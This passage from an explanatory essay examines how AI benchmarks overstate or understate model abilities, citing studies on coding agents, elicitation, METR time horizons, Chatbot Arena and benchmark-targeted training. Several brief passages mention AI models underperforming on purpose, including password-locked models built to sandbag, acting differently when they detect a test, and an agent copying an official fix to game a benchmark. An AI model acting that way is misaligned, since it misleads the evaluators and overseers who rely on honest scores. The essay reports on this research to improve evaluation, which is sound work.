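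People also checked a smaller share of pull requests for faults. The share they reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share they commented on in writing fell from 39% to 21%. AI reviewers covered 84% by the end, up from 19%. He and his colleagues treat their estimate as an upper limit for the industry, because the company had many new projects and did not cap spending. Its monthly bill for one tool, Claude Code, rose from $42 to $856 per developer.

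A more typical rollout produced a smaller gain. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) estimates that Microsoft engineers who adopted Claude Code or a similar agent merged about 24% more pull requests over four months. The engineers already had other AI tools, so this is the gain from adding agents, not the full effect of AI.

### More code but few more releases

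*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers through three generations of tools. The earliest suggested code as a developer typed, later ones worked alongside the developer, and the newest could finish a task alone. The table shows the combined effect of all three.

| Output per developer | Compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
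| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured in commits, therefore rose by 180% and releases by 30%. Demirer and colleagues explain the difference with a "weak link" model, in which more code is of limited use unless people can also review, test and release it. A simplified version with one human step shows how this works. If c is the amount of code, h is the amount of human work on it, and both start at 1, then

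output = (½c⁻³ + ½h⁻³)^(−1/3).

The exponents reflect the researchers' estimate of how poorly code substitutes for human work, while the equal weights are an assumption. Raising c to 2.8 without changing h raises output by 24%. Unlimited code would raise it by only 26%, so a better coding model would add almost nothing until the human step became faster.

The figures for commits and releases come partly from different people. To calculate a percentage change in releases, Demirer and colleagues needed developers who had already published one, and only about one in eight adopters of GitHub's autonomous agent had. They also compared each adopter with a similarly active developer from one year earlier, because current developers without visible AI use might be using it privately. Other changes during that year could therefore affect the results. Still, the drop from commits to releases is so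 large that these problems probably don't explain all of it.

The number of new apps rose sharply in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four marketplaces studied. The new apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet.

In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) looked for the bottleneck in 718 companies. After a company adopted coding agents, its engineers wrote 30% more lines of code and opened 23% more pull requests. The number of finished tasks and projects did not rise significantly, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12%. Tasks did not seem to have become longer, a change that could have hidden a gain. Code reviews took longer and involved more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of the code for changes.

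### Telling a weak tool from a slow step

| Cause | Example | Did the test score overestimate the tool? |
|---|---|---|
| Less accurate than claimed | Epic's first sepsis model | Yes |
| Different inputs | Retinopathy screening in northern India | Yes, for those clinics |
| Another step limits the result | Code waiting for review | Not for this reason alone |

An organisation can separate these causes if it records each step. It can then check the tool's outputs against what later proved true, compare the tool's inputs with the test data, and track what people did with each output.

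Suppose a sepsis model catches 60 of 100 cases, as version 2 did at the setting above, and staff respond to 13% of alerts, the rate Mirugwe reports for one health system in 2023. About eight patients would benefit. A perfect model would raise that to 13 if the response rate stayed the same. If staff responded to every alert, the original model would help 60. This is only an illustration, because the two rates come from different settings, but in such a hospital the low response rate would be a larger problem than the cases the model misses.

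A weak tool can also cause the slow step. Staff stop answering alerts when most are false, so a more accurate sepsis model might raise the response rate. In software, reviewers may be slow because they have more code to review or because the code is worse. Chen and Stratton found that a larger share of changes needed revision, which suggests worse code. A study by He and colleagues found that AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer from first human review to merging but did not go through more rounds of revision, which is more consistent with a shortage of reviewers' time. A company could test which explanation fits by having reviewers assess human and AI changes of similar size without knowing which are which, as METR's maintainers did.

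## Abilities that tests missed

A system can also score low on a test of something it can do. This can result from coding tests so strict that they reject working code, a poor prompt, too little computing time, or questions that have no answer.

### Performance and competence

Psychologists distinguish performance, which is what someone does on a particular occasion, from competence, which is the underlying knowledge or skill. A child who can add may still do badly on an addition test if the teacher reads the questions too fast. In 2020, the psychologist Chaz Firestone applied this distinction to comparisons between people and machines. According to *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, he argued that a score may not reflect competence, because testers often give people and machines the task in different ways.

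*Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) reported that a program's accuracy collapsed when photographs it could only just recognise were cropped slightly more. Earlier researchers had found this collapse in people but hardly any drop in a program, which seemed to show a basic difference in how the two see. However, they had tested both on photographs cropped until people, not the program, could only just recognise the object.

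A task can also demand skills besides the one it is meant to test. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* cites work by Hu and Frank, who showed that such extra demands can hide a language model's abilities. To test grammar, for example, researchers can ask a model whether a sentence is grammatical, or check which of two sentences it assigns a higher probability. The first method also requires the model to understand a question about grammar. Hu and Frank found that extra demands lowered small models' scores the most, so a harder format can exaggerate the difference between a small model and a large one.

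Nobody can observe competence directly, so a model's defenders can use the distinction to excuse any failure by blaming the test. To show that a test missed an ability, they need to get the same model to do the task after a specific change in the prompt, tools or computing budget.

### Old failures and current models

The language researcher Samuel Bowman argued in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) that his colleagues often made AI systems look less capable than they were. One of his main examples is Jia and Liang's reading experiment, in which added sentences misled 16 systems. Researchers were still citing it years later as evidence about "current" systems. The best of the 2017 systems had an F1 of 39 on the altered passages, but XLNet, released in 2019, scored 69. XLNet still had the weakness to a lesser degree, scoring 20 points lower than on the ordinary test.

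Bowman checked how old the evidence usually was by taking a random sample of ten papers from a 2021 conference that analysed language models. None covered a model released after the summer of 2019, and five covered only BERT, from 2018. The choice of model could greatly change the result. On a test of common sense in SuperGLUE, BERT scored slightly below chance and the newer DeBERTa scored 96%. Ten papers are too few to measure precisely how far analyses lag behind new models, but anyone who reads about the latest successes alongside analyses of older models will get a confused picture of what AI can do.

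In these cases the original tests were sound, but later readers misapplied them. In Bowman's other example, the test itself is flawed. Some researchers build test sets only from questions that a particular model gets wrong, as with the photographs in ImageNet-A, so that model scores zero however capable it is. A careful person could also score zero on a set made up only of questions where they disagreed with the majority.

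Bowman accepts that hype is a problem and gives Microsoft's translation claim as an example, but he worries that underclaiming makes critics less effective. A company that can see its system working has little reason to trust researchers who deny that it works, and may then ignore their accurate warnings about bias. He also worries that underclaiming leaves society less prepared for more capable systems. His examples show that underclaiming happened, but not that it was as common as overclaiming.

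### Asking models to write out their reasoning

A well-known case of a prompt revealing an ability involves BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 language tasks. In 2022, Suzgun and colleagues selected 23 tasks on which no reported model had beaten the average human rater, and called them BIG-Bench Hard. They gave each model a few solved examples before every question. In one version the examples showed only the answers, and in the other they also showed the reasoning, so the model wrote out its own reasoning before answering.

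| Average score on BIG-Bench Hard | Answer only | With written reasoning | Tasks above the average human rater, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 56.6% | 73.9% | 17 of 23 |
| PaLM | 52.3% | 65.2% | 10 of 23 |

The average human rater scored 67.7%, so Codex went from well below that baseline to above it with no further training. The best raters, however, averaged about 94%.

*Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023) describes a test of whether the examples taught the models how to solve the tasks. The reasoning in the examples was deliberately illogical, yet scores on BIG-Bench Hard improved by about as much as with correct reasoning. The models could not have learned a valid method from invalid examples, so they must already have had most of what they needed.

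But some of the new scores may be too high. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025), which introduces a harder successor, notes that models can solve some of the old tasks with shortcuts. In one task, the model has to name a shape from drawing commands, and the answer is always "triangle" if three of the commands draw a line. The same benchmark can therefore understate a model's ability with one prompt and overstate it with another.

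*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) reported that prompting the largest PaLM model to write out its reasoning raised its score on GSM8K from about 18% to 57%. Small models wrote fluent but illogical reasoning and often did worse than when they answered directly. The technique seemed to the researchers to help most when the model was large, the problem took several steps, and bigger models had been making little progress on the test.

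### Tools, further training and more computing time

In 2023, Davidson and colleagues collected published results on ways to improve a model after its main training, including better prompts, tools such as a web browser, and software that picks the best of several answers. To compare them, they estimated how much more computing a developer would have needed in training to get the same improvement. If s(C) is the score of a model trained with an amount of computing C, and a tool raises that score to s′, then the gain is the number k for which

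s(kC) = s′.

Most of the methods improved performance as much as a more than fivefold increase in training compute would, and some matched a more than twentyfold increase. Methods that involved further training typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. The estimates are rough and apply to particular benchmarks, and researchers are more likely to publish methods that work. Even so, the estimates show why a developer's test of a model on its own can be out of date soon after release, once users have added tools to it.

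In 2024, Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to do badly on tasks unless the prompt contained a password, then tested whether further training could restore the ability without the password. Training on a few good examples was often enough to restore it fully, and training on one kind of task sometimes restored abilities on others. Because the researchers had hidden the abilities themselves, they knew the models were recovering a skill, not learning it from the examples. They warned that the method may be unreliable when nobody can supply good examples, as could happen if a model is better at a task than the people testing it.

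More computing time can also raise scores. In a January 2025 paper, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model R1-Zero got 71.0% on the 2024 AIME, a US school maths competition, with one answer per problem. When the model answered each problem 64 times and the testers took the most common answer, it got 86.7%. Researchers raised the score of another model, s1, from 50% to 57% on the same competition by making it continue reasoning when it would otherwise have stopped. The competition has only 30 problems, so that was two more correct answers. The gains levelled off after several such extensions.

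Using extra computing to answer a question many times and take the most common answer can make an unreliable ability reliable, but it can't supply missing knowledge. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and its wrong answers are all different, the right answer will nearly always be the most common among 64 attempts. But if the model makes the same mistake 45% of the time, that mistake will usually be the most common answer.

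### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, researchers at Apple, including some who had worked on *GSM-Symbolic*, published *The Illusion of Thinking*. They tested reasoning models on four puzzles that they could make larger without changing the rules. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution takes

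2ⁿ − 1 moves.

The models solved small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to zero on puzzles beyond a certain size. Near that size, they also began writing less reasoning, although they had not reached their output limit. Giving them the procedure for solving the Tower of Hanoi hardly helped. The Apple team concluded that the models had fundamental limits in reasoning and in following exact procedures.

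*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* appeared within days as a reply, under the names of Alex Lawsen and an Anthropic model. Lawsen later said that it had begun as a joke and contained mistakes, but its objection to the River Crossing puzzles was decisive. In these puzzles, pairs of people have to cross a river under restrictions on who may be left with whom. There is no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, but the Apple team had still counted failures on those versions against the models.

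Another objection in the reply was that the models had run out of room to write their answers, but this explains less. If each move takes about ten tokens, a 15-disk solution needs about 330,000 tokens, so no model could have written one within the 64,000-token limit. But a ten-disk solution has 1,023 moves and needs only about 10,000 tokens, and the models were already failing at around that size.

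*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, published in July 2025, repeated both experiments. With the impossible puzzles removed, models solved River Crossing puzzles with more than 100 pairs, so the earlier collapse there was an artefact of the test. They still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks, even when the researchers let them work in stages, so that collapse was at least partly real.

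The real part of the drop is harder to interpret because a single illegal move counted as complete failure. If a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time and its errors are independent, it has an 88% chance of completing the 127 moves for seven disks but only a 36% chance of completing the 1,023 moves for ten. A small, constant error rate could therefore cause a steep drop in the score even if reasoning doesn't break down at any particular puzzle size. Such an error rate can't explain everything, since the models also cut their reasoning short.

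Later in 2025, another team completed the 20-disk version, which takes more than a million moves, without an error. The team had a language model make one move at a time, told the model which procedure to follow, and used voting to catch mistakes. The result shows that a model can carry out a very long procedure with the right software around it, but not that the model could have planned the solution or kept track of it alone. Models could also write a short program that prints the moves, but this program is a standard exercise in programming courses, so writing it may test memory more than reasoning.

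The Apple experiment was good evidence that early-2025 models made mistakes in long, exact procedures when they worked alone, but weak evidence that they could not reason.

### METR's tests run short of hard tasks

METR measures models by their 50% time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes half the time, measured in hours of a skilled person's work. In November 2026, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) that the abilities needed for AI research were improving quickly and becoming harder to measure.

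The measurement problem had been clear since the beginning of the year. In January, the longest measured horizon was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5, and the forecaster Ajeya Cotra predicted that it would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026. By early March, METR had estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Cotra, who had joined METR by then, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecast already looked much too low. But the confidence interval for the new estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Although METR had recently increased the number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31, the test was nearly saturated again.

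A test without hard enough tasks gives only a lower bound. METR's method assumes that a model's chance of success p falls along a smooth curve as the human time t rises. The curve can be written as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ),

where h is the time horizon and b is how steeply success falls. Suppose the longest tasks take eight hours and a model solves 80% of them. The horizon is then 16 hours if b is 2, 32 hours if b is 1, and 128 hours if b is ½. Shorter tasks give some information about b, but the answer still depends on the curve keeping its shape beyond the last task. All the test shows directly is that the horizon is longer than eight hours, and even that assumes the model's successes were genuine.

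The human times are uncertain too. METR measured a task's difficulty by the average time of the people who completed it. A task that one expert finishes in two hours therefore counts as a two-hour task, even if most people give up on it. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), accounting for failed human attempts raised the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. The horizons' doubling rate changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the trend is more reliable than any single horizon estimate.

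A task's difficulty for AI rises unevenly with the time a human needs to complete it. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Progress from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

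The November update added much longer tasks. GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). This is near or above the top of the 15-to-40-hour range that Cotra had thought likely for the end of the year. But most of the human times in the new set are estimates, because paying several experts to spend weeks on each task would be slow and expensive.

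METR also added tasks that require judgement, and models did worse on them. They fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. They also designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The same article reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5's designs "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. That rating is hard to reconcile with none of the designs being useful, unless METR's bar is lower than what its staff would use. METR has too few judgement tasks to measure how fast models are improving at them.

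The same chart may overestimate models on ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026), an author and investor, compared horizons extrapolated from METR's results with records of how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. According to Faisal, Naam put the horizon for real work, at an 80% success rate, at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The extrapolated horizons were 33 and 41 times as long, or roughly nine and six hours. Naam obtained the extrapolated horizons by converting scores on other benchmarks, so part of the gap may come from the conversion. But OpenAI also reported that its models do worse on tasks set by its employees than on METR's original ones. METR's test can therefore understate the length of well-defined tasks that the best models can complete and still overstate how well they would do with vaguer instructions.

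### When a low score does show inability

Extra elicitation has often revealed an ability that a first test missed, but that doesn't mean every low score hides one. Codex scored at or below the average human rater on six of the 23 BIG-Bench Hard tasks even when it wrote out its reasoning. Small models gained nothing from the prompt that more than tripled PaLM's score on GSM8K. The models in the puzzle dispute solved River Crossing once the test was fair, but still failed at the Tower of Hanoi.

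A failed attempt at elicitation is itself evidence. Let q be the probability, before the attempt, that a low score hides an ability, and r the chance that the attempt would reveal the ability if the model had it. If the attempt fails, the probability that the ability is there falls to

q(1 − r) / [q(1 − r) + (1 − q)].

Suppose there is a 30% chance that a model has an ability, and an 80% chance that a test would reveal the ability if the model had it. If the model fails the test, the chance that it has the ability falls to about 8%. If the test had only a 30% chance of revealing the ability, a failure lowers the figure to 23%. Failure on one careless prompt is therefore weak evidence that a model can't do something. Failure after a long and varied effort can be strong evidence, but it rules out the ability only if the effort was certain to reveal it.

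Estimating r is difficult. Testers can hide an ability on purpose, as Greenblatt and colleagues did, and count how often their methods recover it, but abilities hidden for other reasons may be easier or harder to find. A model might also underperform on purpose or act differently when it detects signs of a test, and either would make a low score weaker evidence of inability.

Researchers can also overestimate what a model could originally do. If they train it on thousands of solved examples and it then passes, they may have taught it the skill. One check is to give the same training to a model known to lack the ability. If that model improves just as much, the training probably taught the skill and the original low score was right.

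## Whether optimizing for benchmarks overstates some abilities and hides others

Testers can only draw out abilities they think to look for. Developers know which abilities the popular benchmarks test and have good reasons to concentrate on them. They choose training data that raises the scores, compare versions of a model on the same tests, and decide which results to publish. If these habits have a large effect, models will seem better at the tested abilities than they are, and their other abilities will go unnoticed.

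Lambert (2026), in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, argues that the field knows much more clearly how to raise scores than how to create meaningful tests of the best models. Developers' choices about which scores to publish are the easiest to observe. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 reported no scores on MMLU or MATH-500, and that a missing score is often a deliberate choice. Leaving these tests out makes sense because both are nearly saturated, but a developer can also omit an embarrassing result without disclosing it.

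### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once a government relies on it for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. In 2018 David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four forms of the law.

| Form | What goes wrong | Example from AI testing |
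|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing the highest score also selects for luck | A developer publishes the best of ten variants |
| Extremal | The link between score and ability fails at extreme values | Near a test's ceiling, a higher score can mean matching the answer key's mistakes |
| Causal | Something raises the score without raising the ability | A model practises one exam format |
| Adversarial | A participant exploits the measure | An agent copies the official fix from a project's history |

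A remedy for one form of benchmark optimization may not work for another. Retesting the best-scoring variant on new questions removes the advantage it got from luck, but if the new questions have the same format, the benefit of practising that format remains.

### The best of ten equal models

Suppose a developer trains ten variants of a model, all equally able, and tests each one once. The scores have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard error of one point. The highest of k such errors has an expected value of

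E(k) = k ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)ᵏ⁻¹ dx,

where φ is the density of the standard bell curve and Φ(x) is the chance that a single error is below x. For k = 10, this comes to 1.54. If every variant's true score is 80%, the published score will average about 81.5%, even though each test was fair.

| Variants tested | Expected overestimate, in standard errors |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 30 | 2.04 |

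James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006. *Optimizer's curse* quotes their example with three options, and *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* puts the bias for 30 options at about two standard errors. The bias grows slowly as options are added, so most of it comes from the first few variants a developer tries.

In practice the variants differ, so some of the winner's lead is real. If the variants' true scores have a standard deviation of one point, as large as the error, the best of ten will score about 2.2 points above the group's average, and half of that lead will be luck. The bias is also smaller when all the variants answer the same questions, because an unusually easy set raises every score without affecting which variant wins.

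### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a website where users enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings. On the scale it uses, a model with rating A beats a model with rating B with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400)),

so a 50-point lead means winning about 57% of the votes. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, analysed about two million of these contests and found that a few companies could test many variants privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, and Google had ten private models in the first three months of 2025. The researchers found no private tests by academic laboratories.

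To measure the role of luck, the team entered two identical copies of one model, Aya-Vision-8B. The copies were rated 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were about 20 points either way, so a 17-point gap is unsurprising. With these margins, the best of 27 identical copies would be rated a little over 20 points too high on average. Two different versions of a larger model were 38 points apart, with nine models between them.

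Singh and colleagues also simulated variants of differing quality and found larger gains, but the paper is inconsistent about their size. Its summary gives about 100 points for ten variants, while the main text gives about 50 points for 20. Part of any such gain would be real, since the developer would have chosen a variant that Arena users preferred. The study can't show how much Llama 4's rating benefited, because Meta's private test results are not public.

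Companies also learn from the prompts that users enter on Arena. Google and OpenAI each received roughly a fifth of all Arena data. In a controlled experiment, Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's further training from zero to 70%. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built to resemble Arena, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it improved little on other tasks. This is direct evidence that training can raise a prominent score without a matching gain elsewhere. The researchers disclosed that many of them worked at Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticised.

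### Practice for the exam

A developer can also prepare a model for a test without any leaked questions, for example by adding multiple-choice exercises to its training data. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, measured the effect on 56 base models, which are models that have not yet had the further training that turns them into chatbots. They divided the models at November 2023, around the time when developers began to describe such practices in their reports, and fitted

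score = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r.

Here C is the compute used in training, c is the point at which scores begin to rise above chance, r is the chance score, and N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones. The coefficient θ is therefore the newer models' lead over older models trained with the same amount of compute, which was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

The researchers then prepared every model the same way, with about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests before MMLU and about 600,000 maths problems before GSM8K. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, whose lead shrank until it was no longer statistically significant.

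In another experiment, the researchers scored MMLU by comparing the probabilities a model gives to the full text of each answer, instead of asking for a letter. The newer models then had no significant lead, even without extra training. On ARC and HellaSwag, which testers normally score by full text, the newer models led only after the researchers turned the questions into multiple choice. Much of the apparent progress on MMLU therefore came from skill at answering with a letter rather than from greater knowledge.

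The GSM8K result is harder to interpret because training on hundreds of thousands of solved problems may have taught the older models maths they didn't know. Equal scores afterwards therefore don't prove that the models were equally able before. The study also compares models trained with equal amounts of computing, so a newer model trained with more could still be better. All the models date from 2024 or earlier.

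*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) cites MaxxBench, a test on which models did well on familiar tasks but much worse after small changes to the requirements or the starting code. Either practice on similar tasks or leaked questions could explain the drop.

### Why rankings can hold when scores do not

Image classifiers scored lower on ImageNetV2 than on ImageNet, but their ranking hardly changed. Moritz Hardt describes a stronger case in his essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. Researchers built ImageNot, a set of noisy web pictures as unlike ImageNet as possible except in size, and retrained the main network designs on it from scratch. The designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

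A simplified equation shows why this can happen. Let model i's score on test t be

score = aᵢ + dₜ + pᵢₜ,

where aᵢ is the model's ability, dₜ is how easy the test is, and pᵢₜ is how well the model's training prepared it for that test. When two models take the same test, dₜ cancels out. The order then depends only on ability, provided that the models are equally prepared. That was roughly true of ImageNet, because everyone trained on the same pictures. Language-model developers choose their own data, so a weaker model with more practice can finish ahead.

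When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues equalised models' preparation, the models moved an average of 7.7 places in the ranking on GSM8K, a maths test, and one moved 21 places. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) found that model rankings on GSM8K and MathQA, another maths test, disagreed until the models had comparable preparation.

Hardt sees a further problem in rankings that combine many tests. Suppose model A beats model B on three of five tests and loses to it on the other two. A third model, C, then joins, finishing last on the first three tests and behind B but ahead of A on the other two. If the ranking counts how many opponents each model beats across all the tests, A now has six wins and B has seven. Adding a weaker model has moved B ahead of A, although neither A nor B has changed.

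Image generators may be another exception. *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026) reports that models widely regarded as stronger often score lower on popular image-generation benchmarks, and that these benchmarks no longer match people's preferences. The paper introduces its developers' own model, so they had some interest in which tests readers trust.

### Two claims about untested abilities

People often merge two claims about abilities that benchmarks don't test. One is that high scores on tested abilities lead people to expect too much of untested ones. The other is that models have untested abilities beyond anything on record. The first implies that people overestimate models and the second that they underestimate them, but both can be true of the same model.

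Suppose a model averages 90% on popular benchmarks but would score 60% on planning bus timetables, which nobody has tested. A bus company that expects 90% based on the other scores will overestimate the model, while a researcher who assumes it can't plan timetables because no result exists will underestimate it.

The claims also need different evidence. To test whether benchmark scores overstate ability, researchers have to measure untested abilities and compare the results with predictions based on the existing scores. To find out whether models have abilities that benchmarks miss, researchers have to search widely and use enough elicitation to reveal them. A few surprising successes would show that such abilities exist, but not how well a model performs on average.

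### Chess and other late discoveries

In September 2023, users found that OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a text-completion model, could play chess if they gave it the moves so far in standard notation. The computer scientist Mathieu Acher estimated its rating at about 1750, roughly that of a good club player, although it made an illegal move in about 16% of games. OpenAI had not advertised this ability, and its chat models, including GPT-4, played much less reliably in his tests.

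The model's chess ability may have been intended. A few months later, Burns and colleagues at OpenAI mentioned that GPT-4's training data included chess games, restricted to players rated 1800 or higher, so someone had evidently selected them. If similar games were used to train the text-completion model, OpenAI had prepared it to play chess but had not reported the ability.

MMLU's letter-answer format probably also hid some of the ability of older models in the study of exam practice. The Pythia models, released in 2023, scored no better than chance on MMLU, but after the same preparation as the others, they did about as well as expected for the computing used to train them. Even before that preparation, the older models matched newer ones when testers scored the full text of the answers. Elicitation experiments have likewise brought out abilities that a first test missed.

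These cases show that models can have abilities that benchmarks miss, but not how common such abilities are, because people publicise surprising successes and rarely write about the many unusual tasks at which models fail as expected.

### One general ability, or many that rise together

If all abilities depended on a single one, a model's scores on familiar tests would predict its untested abilities well. Researchers look for such a shared ability with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of test scores that accounts for the most variation between models. Psychologists use similar methods on human test results, where one general factor typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation.

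| Study | Data | Share of variation in the main component |
|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 models, 12 tests | About 66% |
| Krakauer | 19 models, 5 tests | 90% |
| Epoch AI | Benchmarks from 2023 onwards | About half |

The table's first row comes from *Evidence of interrelated cognitive like capabilities in large language models*, the second from Krakauer (2026), *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, and the third from Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks of the same type and still 0.68 for those of different types, such as maths and coding.

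Some of this agreement arises because the data cover several years. Among children aged 3 to 15, the taller ones know more words because height and vocabulary both increase with age, even though they are separate traits. Similarly, a 2025 model beats a 2019 model on almost everything, which raises every correlation. When Krakauer compared models within shorter periods on four tests, the main component's share fell from 92% in 2023 and early 2024 to 64% after reasoning models arrived. But the last group contained only four models, and with so few, even unrelated scores could produce a main component nearly that large.

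Other studies disagree about the number of factors. *ADELE technical blog* cites 2023 work by Burnell and colleagues that found three: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. Epoch AI found a weaker second component that combined good results on computer tasks with poorer ones on vision and advanced maths. Anthropic's Claude models scored highest on it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found similar exceptions when it predicted scores from a single ability number. Claude models beat the prediction on SWE-bench Verified and fell short on GeoBench, a test of working out where a picture was taken.

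Epoch AI offers two explanations for the large general component. In what it calls the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so improving it improves them all. In the "contingent" world, abilities are separate, but developers work to improve each one because customers want all of them. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds, but untested abilities would be weaker in the contingent world because developers have not worked on them. Epoch AI regards the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic had concentrated on coding and its models were not exceptional at advanced maths.

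### Narrow and broad targets

For *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), a team that included Apple researchers selected web pages for training according to how closely they resembled benchmark questions. The team used questions from the benchmarks' training sets, not their test sets, and removed overlapping text from the main data collection. They then compared models of the same size on ten standard benchmarks and 39 others.

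| Web pages selected to resemble | Average on ten standard benchmarks | Average on 39 others |
|---|---|---|
| The ten standard benchmarks | 66.5 | 44.2 |
| The 39 others | 65.0 | 46.4 |
| Neither (an existing quality filter) | 64.8 | 46.3 |

Targeting the ten standard benchmarks raised their average by 1.7 points over the existing filter, but lowered the average on the other 39 by 2.1 points. The model that scored best on the ten standard tests therefore scored worst on the rest. The same reversal appeared with a second collection of web text. Targeting a single benchmark lowered scores on other tests far more. Smaller training runs that targeted WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, scored 27.7% on MMLU, barely above chance, compared with 53.0% for runs that targeted MMLU.

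Later stages of training can similarly weaken some abilities. When Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used human feedback to teach GPT-3 to follow instructions in 2022, the model got worse at several standard tests, including SQuAD and French-to-English translation. Mixing in some of the kind of text used in its original training greatly reduced these declines.

The Apple experiment also contains the best evidence for the opposite view. Selecting pages that resembled the 39 varied benchmarks raised the average score on the ten standard ones, which that selection had not targeted, by 1.7 points over unfiltered text in both collections. Targeting one to five benchmarks did little for scores on the ten, but they rose steadily as more targets were added. Today's leading developers are closer to the case with many targets. Google listed results on 19 benchmarks when it launched Gemini 3, and a company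 that tries to improve on so many kinds of task may find it easiest to make the model better in general. Tested and untested abilities could then improve together, with little systematic bias.

The experiment can't show how far this holds for the leading models. Its models had only seven billion parameters and a fixed amount of training text, so every page chosen for one skill took the place of one that might have helped another. Larger models did best with a wider selection of pages, which suggests that narrow targeting becomes less attractive as models grow.

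### A measurement that would decide between them

The views differ in how much an untested ability improves when tested ones do. Researchers could compare an older and a newer model and calculate

T = gain on untested abilities / gain on tested abilities,

with both gains in a common unit, such as the standard deviation of scores among a fixed group of earlier models. If broad training lifts everything together, T should be close to 1. A value between 0 and 1 would mean that benchmark progress overstates progress elsewhere, and a negative value would mean that it comes at the expense of other abilities. In the Apple experiment, the narrow selection raised the targeted scores and lowered the rest, so its T was negative.

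The choice of untested abilities matters most. Epoch AI proposes checking whether scores on an uncontaminated benchmark of an unusual ability follow the general component, but warns that tests attract attention when the best models do badly on them. Using famous new benchmarks would therefore make T look too low. An independent group could avoid this by drawing tasks at random from a long list, writing the questions privately and giving every model the same preparation.

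One unusual test, EBR-bench, has models play a complex board game, Earthborne Rangers, repeatedly to see whether they learn from experience. Mantell and Stewart reported in July 2026 that models had shown little sign of such learning so far. A single test can't settle the question, particularly one aimed at a suspected weakness.

The same random tasks could show how often models have unrecorded abilities. Before testing, developers and outside forecasters would predict how well each model would do. If models given strong elicitation beat those predictions much more often than they fell short, people would be overlooking abilities. A high T would not show this, because two abilities can improve at the same rate while everyone underestimates one of them.

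Only developers know what their models were trained on, so a task that is new to outsiders may have appeared thousands of times in a model's training. Developers would have to search their training data for each of the chosen tasks, or let someone else search it, before anyone could say that an ability was not targeted in training.
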